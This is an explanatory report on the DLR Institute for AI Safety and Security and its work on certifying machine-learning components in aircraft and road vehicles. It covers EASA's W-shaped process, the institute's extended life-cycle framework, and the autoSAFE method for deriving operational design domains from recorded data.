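# Safe and certifiable AI at the DLR Institute for AI Safety and Security

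## What is the institute, and why is machine learning hard to certify?

The Institute for AI Safety and Security is part of the German Aerospace Center (Deutsches Zentrum für Luft- und Raumfahrt, DLR) and has sites in Ulm and Sankt Augustin. Its researchers study how engineers can build artificial intelligence (AI) into aircraft, road vehicles, trains, ships and energy networks without making them less safe. The institute also aims to make such systems fit for certification. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets the safety rules for its use. For aircraft in Europe, that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

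DLR works on aeronautics, space, energy, transport and security. It has about 10,000 employees in 55 institutes and facilities, according to Felderer's *Risk-Driven Testing and Certification in Simulated Environments*. It founded the institute in 2020, according to Schab's *Frank Köster appointed Professor of AI Safety and Security* (2026), and officially opened it on 22 November 2022. According to DLR's opening announcement, *Research for reliable and secure artificial intelligence* (2022), it created the institute because AI was already in use in transport, aerospace and energy supply, and it wanted to combine its existing AI research and put more effort into making the technology dependable.

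The institute's German name is Institut für KI-Sicherheit, and *Sicherheit* means both safety (working without dangerous faults) and security (withstanding attack). When the institute opened, DLR assigned safety to Ulm, with up to 75 staff, and security to Sankt Augustin, with 45. The Ulm group was to develop test methods for AI, such as the software an automated car uses to perceive its surroundings, while colleagues in Sankt Augustin worked on protecting algorithms and on controlled sharing of sensitive data. At the opening they demonstrated an example of such sharing, with algorithms evaluating a car's data while the sensitive part stayed in the car. In practice the sites' work overlaps, and the institute's main paper on aviation certification has authors at both.

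DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* lists four scientific departments. AI Engineering, which Sven Hallerbach heads from Ulm, covers the resilience and cost of AI systems and how people work with them. DLR's *AI Engineering* gives the example of bringing human experts into the training of a model. Algorithms & Hybrid Solutions develops safe learning methods. Safety-Critical Data Infrastructures handles secure data exchange, and Execution Environments & Innovative Computing Methods protects the hardware and software on which AI runs, including future quantum computers. A fifth department, Business Development & Strategy, handles social acceptance and technology transfer.

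Frank Köster, a computer scientist from DLR's Institute of Transportation Systems, was the founding director. He also took up a chair at Ruhr University Bochum in December 2025, and on 3 February 2026 Schab still described him as running the institute. DLR now lists Michael Felderer, who has also worked at its Institute of Software Technology, as acting director. Its page doesn't date the change, which must have happened after 3 February.

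A newer public body, the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI, or Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut), has almost the same name. It stems from a National Security Council decision of 8 June 2026. As Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) recount in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, it began as a core group drawn from the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. The group was reportedly at work by early August, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August. Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) placed the start in Berlin, but Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, described four cities as still competing to host it.

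DE-AISI assesses what advanced AI models can do and what risks they bring for the country. The DLR institute works on the narrower engineering problem of whether a particular machine with a learned component is safe enough to operate. Neither body certifies anything, because DE-AISI has a non-regulatory mandate and DLR does research.

### Stated emphasis and published work

DLR describes the institute's contribution as "primarily for ground-based transport systems", meaning road, rail and water, but the institute's publications cover a wider range of subjects. DLR's *Einträge mit Themengebiet "Institut für KI-Sicherheit"*, a list generated on 10 April 2026, has 204 entries. About twenty of the titles concern aviation, and about as many concern road vehicles. A large part of the rest, including work on quantum machine learning, the prediction of chaotic systems and the statistical physics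 of disordered materials, has no direct link to transport.

The institute works on road vehicles too, and it shares the coordination of Safe AI Engineering, a €34.5 million project on automated driving that DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* describes. But its aviation titles are often about certification, operating conditions and collision avoidance, while its road titles cover simulation, pedestrian detection, attacks on traffic-sign recognition and cooperative driving, with only a few on approval. Titles are a crude measure, since one project can yield several, but they suggest that the institute's work on certification is mainly about aircraft.

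Rail is one of the institute's stated aims, but the list contains no title on approving AI for railways. The closest entry is a 2025 paper by Kipper and colleagues on a common vocabulary for data from different modes of transport. DLR does take part in a project on approving AI for safety-critical railway uses, which Chemnitz University of Technology helped to start, but DLR's *KI-Systeme* credits the contribution to another DLR institute, the Institute of Transportation Systems.

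DLR's *AI & Shipping* has a single line about optimising digital transport chains. The list adds two papers from 2025, one by Albrecht and colleagues on the limits of meaningful human control over AI at sea, and one by Reif and colleagues on attacking the speech recognition used for maritime radio. DLR's *AI & Energy* is just as brief about supporting the energy transition. For this sector, the list has a 2024 benchmark by Brucke and colleagues of one machine-learning technique for forecasting household energy demand, which concerns accuracy rather than approval. The list shows no certification result in any of these three sectors.

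### Why a trained model does not fit the rules

The institute's fullest account of the problem is *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2025). Nine of the paper's ten authors work at the institute, and the tenth, Umut Durak, works at DLR's Institute of Flight Systems. One of its examples is ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft, known as intruders, and advises pilots, for example, to climb or descend. Its decision logic consists of large numeric tables. The institute's researchers study versions in which a neural network replaces these tables, which makes the system hard to certify.

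Aviation's standard development process is the V-model. Engineers start at the top of the left arm of the V with the requirements for the whole system, break them down into requirements for subsystems and single components, and write the code at the bottom. They then work up the right arm, which has a matching test for every step on the left. Suppose ACAS X must update its advisory once per second. An engineer can point to the lines of code that meet this requirement and to the test that checks them. An inspector can trace the requirement to the code and the test, or start from either and trace it back to the requirement.

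The requirement that matters most is that the system should avoid near mid-air collisions, but no line of code in a neural network corresponds to it. The code that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and it looks the same whether the network's advice is good or terrible. The behaviour depends on the weights, the many numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs match the examples. Training the same network on different examples changes its behaviour without changing the code. Ordinary measures of testing also become uninformative. Running every line at least once is some evidence that conventional software has been tested thoroughly, but a handful of inputs is enough to run every line of a network's code.

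Christensen and colleagues object mainly to the V-model's fixed order of steps. Machine learning developers collect data, train, find a weakness, then collect more data and train again, so a process that leaves testing until the end suits them badly. EASA has responded with the W-shaped process, which adds steps for data and training and runs beside the V-model. The fixed order is arguably a smaller obstacle than the inability to trace a requirement through to the system's behaviour, because engineers can repeat the V-model's steps, but repeating them does not make that tracing possible.

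The evidence for certifying a learned model has to come from the data and from measured performance. MLEAP, a project initiated by EASA, examined the use of machine learning in speech-to-text for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and maintenance inspection by camera. Christensen and colleagues report that the project found it hard to judge whether a dataset is complete and representative, because this requires knowing exactly how far a phenomenon extends and how it is distributed. Developers who knew that would have much less need of a learned model.

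Attackers can also alter an input so that a network produces a wrong output. A network's output comes without an explanation, so pilots may need a brief one along with the advisory. Learning in flight would complicate both the network's design and its certification, so Christensen and colleagues recommend freezing the weights during operation.

### How strict the process has to be

Aviation assigns each aircraft system a development assurance level (DAL) from A (the highest) to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. That effect is catastrophic at DAL A, hazardous at B, major at C and minor at D. At DAL E, a failure has no effect on safety, so no certification is necessary. The higher the level, the stricter the development process and the checks.

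The DAL measures harm and takes no account of how much a system decides for itself. EASA has therefore added three levels for AI. A level 1 system assists a human. At level 2 human and machine work as a team. Level 3 is advanced automation, up to decisions that a human cannot override. The two scales are independent, as the examples in Christensen and colleagues show:

| System | DAL | EASA AI level |
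|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations on the in-flight entertainment system | E | 1 |
| The same system with a chatbot that helps passengers to choose | E, most likely | 2 |
| Camera-based landing aid that leaves the decisions to the pilots | Clearly higher than E | 1, most likely |
| ACAS X | B | No official rating |

The landing aid is at the lowest level of EASA's AI scale, but its errors could still contribute to a crash. In May 2025, when the paper appeared, only the DAL counted in certification, and the AI levels were preparation for later rules. ACAS X has a DAL of B, so every new version has to go through extensive certification and a developer cannot quickly send an improved network to the fleet.

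### Saying where the system will work

If the evidence for a network comes from data, someone has to specify which conditions the data must cover. That specification starts with the concept of operations (ConOps), a short document agreed by all stakeholders that describes what a system is for and how people will use it. For ACAS X, it might include the aim of avoiding near mid-air collisions and the rule of one update per second.

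Engineers derive the operational domain (OD) from the ConOps. In EASA's usage, the OD is the set of operating conditions for which they design the whole AI-based system. For ACAS X, it includes the type of airspace, the weather and, most importantly, the intruders, with a permitted range for each quantity. The engineers then define the operational design domain (ODD), which covers only the AI/ML constituent, EASA's name for the part of the system that contains the machine-learning model.

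Readers from the car industry, where the idea originated, can easily misread these terms. SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards the industry follows, use OD for all the operating conditions that can occur, and ODD for those in which an automated driving system should operate safely. EASA uses OD for what SAE and ISO call the ODD, and uses ODD for the learned part alone.

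The conditions for a part (its ODD) can be wider or narrower than the conditions for the whole system (its OD), and Christensen and colleagues point out that the answer can differ from one quantity to the next. For example, the designers of an aircraft system for altitudes up to 40,000 feet may want a network that copes with 42,000, because a model tends to perform better near a boundary if its training examples extend past it. The ODD is then wider than the OD for altitude. The same system may have to work at night while its camera network handles only daylight and a radar takes over after dark, which makes the network's ODD narrower than the OD for lighting.

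The documents depend on one another. If a customer asks for a change to the ConOps, engineers have to recheck the OD and the ODD, even if neither needs to change. The content and structure of such descriptions are well established in road transport. In aviation, EASA requires them for future AI, but their structure was still unsettled in 2025.

With a good description of the ODD, engineers can generate tests automatically from the range of each quantity. Showing that the tests cover the whole ODD is much harder. Altitude is continuous, so no finite set of tests can include every value, and each additional quantity, such as the intruder's speed, heading or distance, multiplies the number of combinations. Christensen and colleagues treat measuring that coverage as an open research problem.

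## What development process does the institute propose?

The institute proposes an extended version of EASA's W-shaped process. Christensen and colleagues keep all of EASA's steps, put the ConOps, OD and ODD before them, give each of these documents its own test, and add a phase for after the system enters service.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA describes the process in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). Its purpose is learning assurance, which requires developers to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in the data and the training. They must also show that the model meets its specified performance, generalises to new inputs and is robust to disturbances. The process is shaped like a W. It goes down from requirements to training, up to a check of the trained model, down to the model's installation on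 the aircraft's hardware, and up through the final tests.

Engineers first write requirements for the AI/ML constituent, including its performance, its resistance to attack and its ability to detect inputs it was not designed for. They list the quantities in its ODD and trace each one to the OD where they can. Some quantities, such as the contrast of a camera image or blur from vibration, have no counterpart in the OD. The engineers also write requirements for the data's accuracy, resolution, labelling, origin and protection against corruption.

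In the next step, data management, developers collect, label and clean the data and check them against those requirements. EASA lists several possible problems: the data may all come from a single source, the camera used in development may differ from the one in the aircraft, and people make mistakes when they label images by hand. Cleaning can also make the data less accurate if someone removes a rare but genuine case as an outlier. Developers therefore have to be able to trace every dataset back to its source and reproduce each change.

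They must also show that the data cover the whole ODD (completeness) and follow the distribution that the system will meet in service (representativeness). One way to check completeness is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the examples in each, but six quantities with ten intervals each give a million boxes. Standard statistical tests can check representativeness by comparing the distribution of a simple quantity such as altitude with the expected one, but images vary in too many ways for that to be enough. EASA expects completeness checks to need several methods and, in most cases, a lot of expert judgement.

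The developers then split the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare candidate models, and the test set to judge the result. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. Ideally it consists of real recordings, with synthetic data for conditions such as those beyond the flight envelope. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a more detailed model. Their test data may come entirely from that model. A network that replaces the ACAS X tables would arguably qualify, because the tables contain the right answer for every input they cover.

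Before training starts, in the step called learning process management, the developers choose the network's architecture, the learning algorithm and the acceptable levels of error. They also have to state a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. EASA gives this example of a bound, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

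gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples and d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the complexity of the family of models. If d is 100,000 and N is one million, the bound is about 0.55. A network that errs on 1% of its training examples could then err on more than half of cases in service without violating the bound. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the developers would need about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks. It accepts bounds calculated from test results instead, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large separate test set.

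During training, the developers adjust the model's weights on the training set, measure its performance on the validation set, and repeat with other settings or another type of model until the performance is good enough. They keep the training curves as evidence and show that they can reproduce the result.

To verify the learning, developers run the trained model on the test set. They add sensor noise, try cases at and beyond the edges of the operational design domain (ODD), and search for inputs an attacker might construct. If the results are poor, they go back to the data or the training settings. They may then need a new test set, because the old one is no longer independent once they have used it to decide what to change.

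The developers next convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware. They turn its weights into constants, remove the parts used only for training, and may switch to a simpler number format. Any of these changes, or a different mathematical library, can alter the model's outputs, so the developers repeat the tests on the converted model. They then test it together with the sensors and other components and check it against the requirements from the first step. EASA notes that its existing hardware guidance does not cover graphics processors, which run much of machine learning.

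EASA will at first accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only if no item in the AI/ML constituent has a development assurance level (DAL) of A or B. It also rules out lowering the level of an item inside the constituent. Christensen and colleagues' main example is a DAL B collision avoidance system, so EASA would not initially accept a network performing that system's DAL B function.

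### What the institute adds

Christensen and colleagues compare the W-shaped process with DevOps, a software practice in which development and operation form one repeating cycle. A DevOps team plans, codes, builds and tests, then releases, deploys, operates and monitors, and uses what it has learned to plan the next version. The W-shaped process has counterparts for the first four activities but not the last four. Its testing is more thorough, with a test for every level of the system. The Swiss company Daedalean and EASA had already applied the process to camera-based landing guidance and traffic detection. Christensen and colleagues report that this work largely confirmed that the process was feasible for level 1 systems, but did not cover changes to a model after certification.

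In the extended process, engineers write the ConOps and derive the OD from it. They then set requirements for the system and its subsystems, including the parts without AI, before defining the ODD. The matching tests run in the opposite order. Engineers verify that the constituent works throughout its ODD, test the subsystems and the system, and then repeat the ODD tests on the whole system, this time against the OD. In a final acceptance test, the stakeholders compare the product with the ConOps they agreed on at the start. Release, deployment, operation and monitoring follow.

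Few of these elements are new to EASA. Its guidance already requires a ConOps, an OD and an ODD, and has separate objectives for recording data in service. It also mentions MLOps, a version of DevOps for machine learning, and recommends watching for drift, in which operating conditions move away from the training data. The institute's main contribution is to connect these elements in a loop, so that findings from aircraft in service can lead to changes in the requirements, the data or even the ConOps.

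### A film recommender and a collision avoidance system

Christensen and colleagues compare the film recommender (DAL E) with the collision avoidance system (DAL B) to show how the loop depends on the DAL. Both begin with a ConOps and go through the same development steps, but at release only the collision avoidance system needs certification for each new version.

An airline could update the recommender over the air, for instance by having each aircraft check for a new version once a week. The collision avoidance system might need new hardware as well as new software. The airline would then have to ground the aircraft, probably during scheduled maintenance, and updating the whole fleet could take weeks to years.

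Monitoring also becomes more demanding as the DAL rises. For collision avoidance, the operator would have to track how accurate the predictions are in different conditions, whether the incoming data are intact, whether the software crashes or responds too late, and whether the aircraft is still inside the OD and ODD. The records then have to be sent back to the developers, which is uncommon in aviation.

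For systems that need certification, Christensen and colleagues suggest two cycles. In the fast cycle, developers run the whole operations phase in a flight simulator, fix the problems they find and run it again. Once the system is mature enough, they submit it for certification, and the slow cycle begins in real aircraft. Christensen and colleagues don't specify the number of rounds because it depends too much on the system.

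This arrangement speeds up development, but the results of the fast cycle depend on the quality of its simulator. Christensen and colleagues accept that simulation limits data quality and recommend combining simulated data with real recordings. Lessons from real flights reach the fleet only through the slow cycle, so the fleet, where failures are most serious, is the last to benefit from them.

In both cycles, the network's weights stay frozen during operation, as Christensen and colleagues recommend. The test results apply only to the weights that were tested, and a network that kept learning would soon differ from the one the authority had examined. Copies of the same certified system on two aircraft could also start to give different advice. EASA's guidance does not allow for learning in operation, and the agency will not accept applications that involve it for now. To improve a frozen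 network, developers must train a new version on the ground and take it through the process again.

### The industry standard and EASA's rules

Industry is writing its own standard for the same task, designated both ED-324 and ARP6983. A joint committee of SAE International (group G-34) and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards (group WG-114), is preparing the document, which centres on a machine learning development lifecycle. Christensen and colleagues compared their framework with a 2021 draft of the relevant chapter and found that the two appeared compatible. The draft covered conventional and learned parts in one process and gave more detail than the framework on the lower levels, but it began with system requirements, had no ConOps and ended at release.

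*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a later version of the draft with a W-shaped path and the concept of learning assurance, both close to EASA's. These similarities probably make the draft easier to combine with the institute's framework, but nobody can confirm the fit until the final text exists. The paper also reports that the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little about evaluating the finished one. The same objection would apply to the institute's proposal, which also mainly describes a process.

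The standard is late. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and that month SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (June 2026) still listed it as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), are due in June 2027.

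EASA is also still working on its rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it describes as its response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the agency's summary, for a September 2026 conference, of its recent work, included the first proposal but not the second.

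On 3 June 2026 the agency also published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and level 3 automation. Like the older W-shaped process, the institute's framework covers only supervised learning, so the new guidance could give the institute a way to extend it.

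Developers do not have to wait for all of this, because EASA can set conditions for an individual project based on the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA had begun to do so, with the first formal approvals expected by the end of 2025.

### Objections and evidence

De Grancey and colleagues (2024) examined whether developers can meet EASA's learning assurance objectives. According to Christensen and colleagues, De Grancey's team did not dispute the general process, but found that developers can check some objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all. EASA's difficulty with generalisation bounds shows how such a problem can arise.

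Christensen and colleagues do not dispute the criticism, but take it as one more sign that the W-shaped process is incomplete. They propose continuous verification with data from operation. This is reasonable for objectives that depend on experiment, since flights in service provide more evidence than a test campaign can. It does little for objectives that no amount of data can verify. It also comes late for certification, because an authority must decide before the aircraft has collected any of these data.

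There is also no evidence yet that the full process works in practice. Christensen and colleagues illustrate it with the film recommender and ACAS X, but did not develop either system with it. One of the journal's reviewers called the example theoretical and asked for a pilot study. Christensen and colleagues replied in the published review record that they had none, and promised a follow-up paper applying the approach to a real problem and discussing its cost. They expect the process to make later certifications faster and cheaper after a higher initial investment, but give no figures. They also leave open how much data should come back from operation, how to transfer it securely, and how to fit the operations phase into existing certification procedures.

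In February 2026, Werner, Christensen and colleagues tested the early steps of the process in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They applied them to PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. All six authors work at the institute. Their method has five steps, from the ConOps to the choice of the network's inputs, and addresses seven of EASA's objectives. It produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same task. The trial is useful evidence that engineers can carry out the start of the process, but it stopped before data management, training and the operations phase. Werner and colleagues state that their framework is not sufficient for a complete assurance case, the structured argument that a system meets its requirements.

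### Safe AI Engineering

The institute is working on a similar life cycle for road vehicles in the Safe AI Engineering project, which it coordinates with DXC Luxoft. DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* announced the three-year project in March 2025. It has 24 partners, and the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy contributes €17.2 million of the €34.5 million budget. The partners listed in DLR's *Project Safe AI Engineering* include Mercedes-Benz, Porsche, Bosch and ZF, as well as the testing company TÜV AI.Lab and the federal road research institute. Several of the companies that would have to use a method from this project would already have seen it.

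The partners are developing a method that covers an AI function from its first concept to monitoring and improvement on the road. Their test case is software that recognises pedestrians. According to DLR's *Safe AI Engineering*, they test the method in three successive use cases, from static scenes to complex, moving traffic. They build on existing road vehicle standards, including ISO 26262 for failures of electronic systems and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI.

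The institute coordinates the project and helps develop the overall method and define the use cases. Much of its technical work concerns data. Carmakers usually record data with one set of sensors, and the partners want to structure their databases so that others can use them independently of the original system. The institute works on normalising the data for this purpose and on assessing their information quality, especially when developers transform data or move them to a new setting. For example, pedestrian images from one car's camera may be less informative for a car whose camera has a different position or resolution.

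The institute also develops methods for monitoring uncertainty estimates, which indicate how far to trust a model's output, and for using them to assess risk. If a detector reports a pedestrian with high uncertainty, for example, the car could slow down, provided the estimate is reliable. DLR describes the project's aims and tasks but gives no results. The project has three years to run from early 2025, so it would not finish before 2028.

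### Use outside the institute

There seems to be no public record of a certified product or adopted standard that uses the institute's methods. They would be most likely to appear in ED-324, but Bezzecchi and colleagues name other sources for that standard's basic concepts, including a French white paper on machine learning in certified systems and a University of York method for autonomous systems. ED-324 and the institute's framework both follow EASA, which would explain their similarities without any direct influence.

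The clearest example of progress with an authority also comes from elsewhere. Collins Aerospace, a US manufacturer, developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the company agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show that the network met the existing rules. The company chose a DAL D function, whose advice the pilot can ignore, so that both sides could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence at little risk.

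## How can a system's operating conditions be derived from data?

The W-shaped process and the institute's extension of it both depend on an ODD for the learned part of the system. Experts normally write the ODD before development starts, and the institute has worked on this approach since at least 2023. In January 2026, its researchers also published a method for building the ODD from recorded data.

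### The expert route

In *From the Concept of Operations towards an Operational Design Domain*, Stefani, Anilkumar Girija and colleagues (2023) followed the expert route for collision avoidance. They defined a ConOps, derived an ODD from it, and generated 50 scenarios largely automatically from the same description. Developers can use such scenarios to test a first draft of the ODD.

Werner and colleagues used a stricter version of this method in their 2026 trial on the collision avoidance system PYCASX. They first wrote a table of conditions for the whole system, each with a permitted range and a note on whether it is included or excluded. For example, both aircraft fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet and climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute. They then identified which conditions matter to each neural network. The network for vertical advice uses only the difference in altitude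 between the two aircraft, so they replaced absolute altitude with that difference. The resulting ODD table also lists each quantity's distribution and the sensor that measures it. Experts review the finished table.

Such a table includes every combination of its listed values, so it describes a box-shaped region. Real conditions seldom fill the whole region because some parameters depend on others. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather.

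*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of one box of operating conditions matters for collisions. The box covers altitude differences of up to 1,500 feet either way and times of up to 60 seconds until the aircraft are closest. The intruder flies level, and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute. With ten seconds left, the pilot's aircraft can change altitude by at most 533 feet. A near collision means coming within 100 feet of the intruder, so it is possible only if the present altitude difference is 633 feet or less. The full range of altitudes matters only when at least 26 seconds remain.

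They divided the box into 192,000 combinations of small intervals, then removed those that this rule excludes and those in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416, of which the institute's existing simulation data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. The reduced set is useful for planning tests but would make a poor ODD, because a network will still have to handle aircraft that are moving apart, and a wrong advisory could turn them back towards each other.

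Stefani and colleagues could write their rule because it follows from simple mechanics. Dependencies that involve weather are much harder to write down in advance. Experts can also get the range of a single parameter wrong. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that includes engineers from Thales and Airbus, gives the example of a takeoff system specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during takeoff, so if the system was also meant for them, the mistake would be discovered only in service.

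### How autoSAFE builds an ODD

Kaakai and colleagues sort data by its position relative to an ODD that engineers have already described. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating the ODD itself from the data. All four authors work at the institute, and they have released the method as an open-source Python tool called autoSAFE. Their revisions since January include replacing hand-picked settings with ones calculated from the data.

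autoSAFE treats each record as a point whose coordinates are the measured quantities, such as altitude difference and time to closest approach. Users first scale the quantities to a common range, so that thousands of feet do not outweigh tens of seconds. The tool sets some records aside for later and merges any that are identical to within the resolution of the measurements. The rest become anchor points.

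Each anchor point gets a kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For an operating condition x, the kernel of anchor i has the value

αᵢ(x) = exp[−½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ]

Here k runs over the quantities, and the variance vᵢₖ sets how wide the kernel is along quantity k. The tool combines all the kernels into one affinity, a number from 0 to 1 that says how strongly the condition belongs to the ODD:

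α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

Suppose two anchors give a condition affinities of 0.6 and 0.5. The combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If the threshold for membership is 0.75, the condition is inside the ODD, although neither anchor would be enough alone. Nobody has to write down how the quantities depend on one another. If no record combines a large altitude difference with a short time, that region has no anchors, so its affinity stays low.

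The width of each kernel follows from the distances between neighbouring anchors. Let N be the number of anchors, m the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and d that distance for one particular anchor. With the default settings, the variance of its kernel is approximately

v ≈ m² · ln N · exp(−d/m)

With 1,000 anchors, an anchor whose neighbour is at the median distance gets a kernel with a standard deviation of about 1.6 m. If the neighbour is five times as far away, the standard deviation drops to about 0.2 m. An isolated record, which is more likely to be an outlier than one in a crowded area, therefore adds very little to the ODD.

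With the old hand-picked kernel widths, the derived ODD extended further past the true boundary as data accumulated, because the small values in the outer parts of many kernels added up. In a test region about ten units across, it overshot the boundary by up to 1.0 unit with few anchors and 3.4 with many. Calculated widths reduced the overshoot to 0.1.

autoSAFE's kernels can be wider along one quantity than another, but they cannot tilt, so a single kernel cannot follow a relationship between two quantities. Christensen and colleagues measured the effect of this on a narrow diagonal band. They scored overlap, which is the area shared by the true and derived regions divided by the area the two cover together. With 100 anchors, tilted kernels scored 0.26 and autoSAFE's scored 0.19. With 1,000 anchors, autoSAFE reached 0.81, so it can learn dependencies but needs plenty of data.

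### Excluding known bad conditions and setting the threshold

Engineers can also supply out-of-distribution (OOD) samples, which are recorded conditions they have marked as outside the ODD. They set a maximum affinity for these samples, which could be lower for more critical systems. The tool finds the OOD sample with the highest affinity, picks the kernel that contributes most to it, and shrinks that kernel's variance by a fixed factor. It repeats this until no OOD sample exceeds the maximum, and Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends.

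Take the condition with an affinity of 0.80 again, and suppose that it is an OOD sample with a bound of 0.1. Halving a kernel's variance squares its affinity at any given point:

| Step | First kernel | Second kernel | Combined affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

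The first kernel ends with an eighth of its original variance and the second with a quarter. Valid conditions close to those two anchors also lose affinity, so each exclusion removes some legitimate operating space. The guarantee holds only at the OOD samples, so a dangerous condition between two of them may still get a high affinity.

The tool then uses the held-out records to set the membership threshold. The user chooses what share of valid conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude. With 999 held-out records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 100th lowest affinity. The next valid record then has at most a 10% probability of falling below the threshold, provided it comes from the same distribution as the held-out records. This guarantee does not limit how many invalid conditions the ODD lets in.

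### Tests on artificial shapes and on collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues first tested autoSAFE on artificial regions with known boundaries. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the anchors. For two separate discs, autoSAFE scored an overlap of 0.86 and the hull 0.49, because the hull included the empty space between the discs. On a ring with a small hole, the two scored almost the same. Two standard methods of estimating density ranked points slightly better than autoSAFE in all the two-dimensional tests, and Christensen and colleagues do not claim that autoSAFE beats them. The case for autoSAFE rests more on its suitability for certification, since the order of the records makes no practical difference to the result and engineers can force the exclusion of particular conditions.

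The method did badly on an artificial five-dimensional region. With 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86% of the test points that lay outside the region. More dimensions leave room for more anchors at a moderate distance from any point, and their small contributions add up. For example, 300 anchors that each contribute 0.01 give a combined affinity of 0.95. Narrower kernels raised the overlap from under 0.03 to as much as 0.65, but Christensen and colleagues have no principled rule yet for how narrow to make them.

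A threshold calculated from held-out records works much better. In separate trials that included the same five-dimensional region, it correctly excluded at least 93.6% of outside points. A user who picked a reasonable-looking threshold by hand could get a nearly useless ODD from the same data.

For aviation, Christensen and colleagues used VCAS and HCAS, simplified versions of ACAS X that give vertical and horizontal advice. They took the anchors from the institute's earlier experiments and compared the derived ODDs with the known ones at a million validation points for each system. Precision is the share of accepted points that belong to the known ODD, and recall is the share of points in the known ODD that the method accepts.

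| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of validation points inside the known ODD | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Precision | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall at the calculated threshold | Roughly 0.6 | Roughly 0.5 |

autoSAFE clearly did better than a method that accepted every point, which would have a precision of 0.789 or 0.738. But the known ODDs in this test are boxes, with no dependencies between quantities. Kernels around records from inside a box rarely reach far beyond it, so high precision was fairly easy to achieve. The test provides little evidence about whether the method can recover complicated dependencies, which is the main reason for using it.

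Christensen and colleagues reasonably attribute the low recall to the records, which contain no data from large parts of the known ODDs. Still, an operator who adopted the derived ODD would lose about half of the conditions the system was designed for. Recording more flights of the same kind would not help much, since two random sets of 5,000 VCAS anchors gave almost the same precision and overlap as all 622,110.

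In another test, the researchers created a gap in the VCAS data by excluding all conditions with an altitude difference of at most 300 feet and no more than eight seconds to closest approach. They then measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from that gap. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them and autoSAFE 4.2%, or 0.55% with added OOD samples. The gap would make no sense as a real operating limit, since pilots most need a collision avoidance system in those conditions. Still, this is the most convincing of the aviation results as a test of the mathematics, because the method had to leave out a region that simple ranges would include.

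### Frequent conditions and safe conditions

An affinity measures how close a condition is to recorded ones, not whether operation there was safe. If aircraft often flew in a dangerous condition, the records would be dense, the kernels wide and the affinity high, so the condition would stay inside the ODD unless someone had marked it as OOD. A safe condition that nobody recorded would stay outside the ODD.

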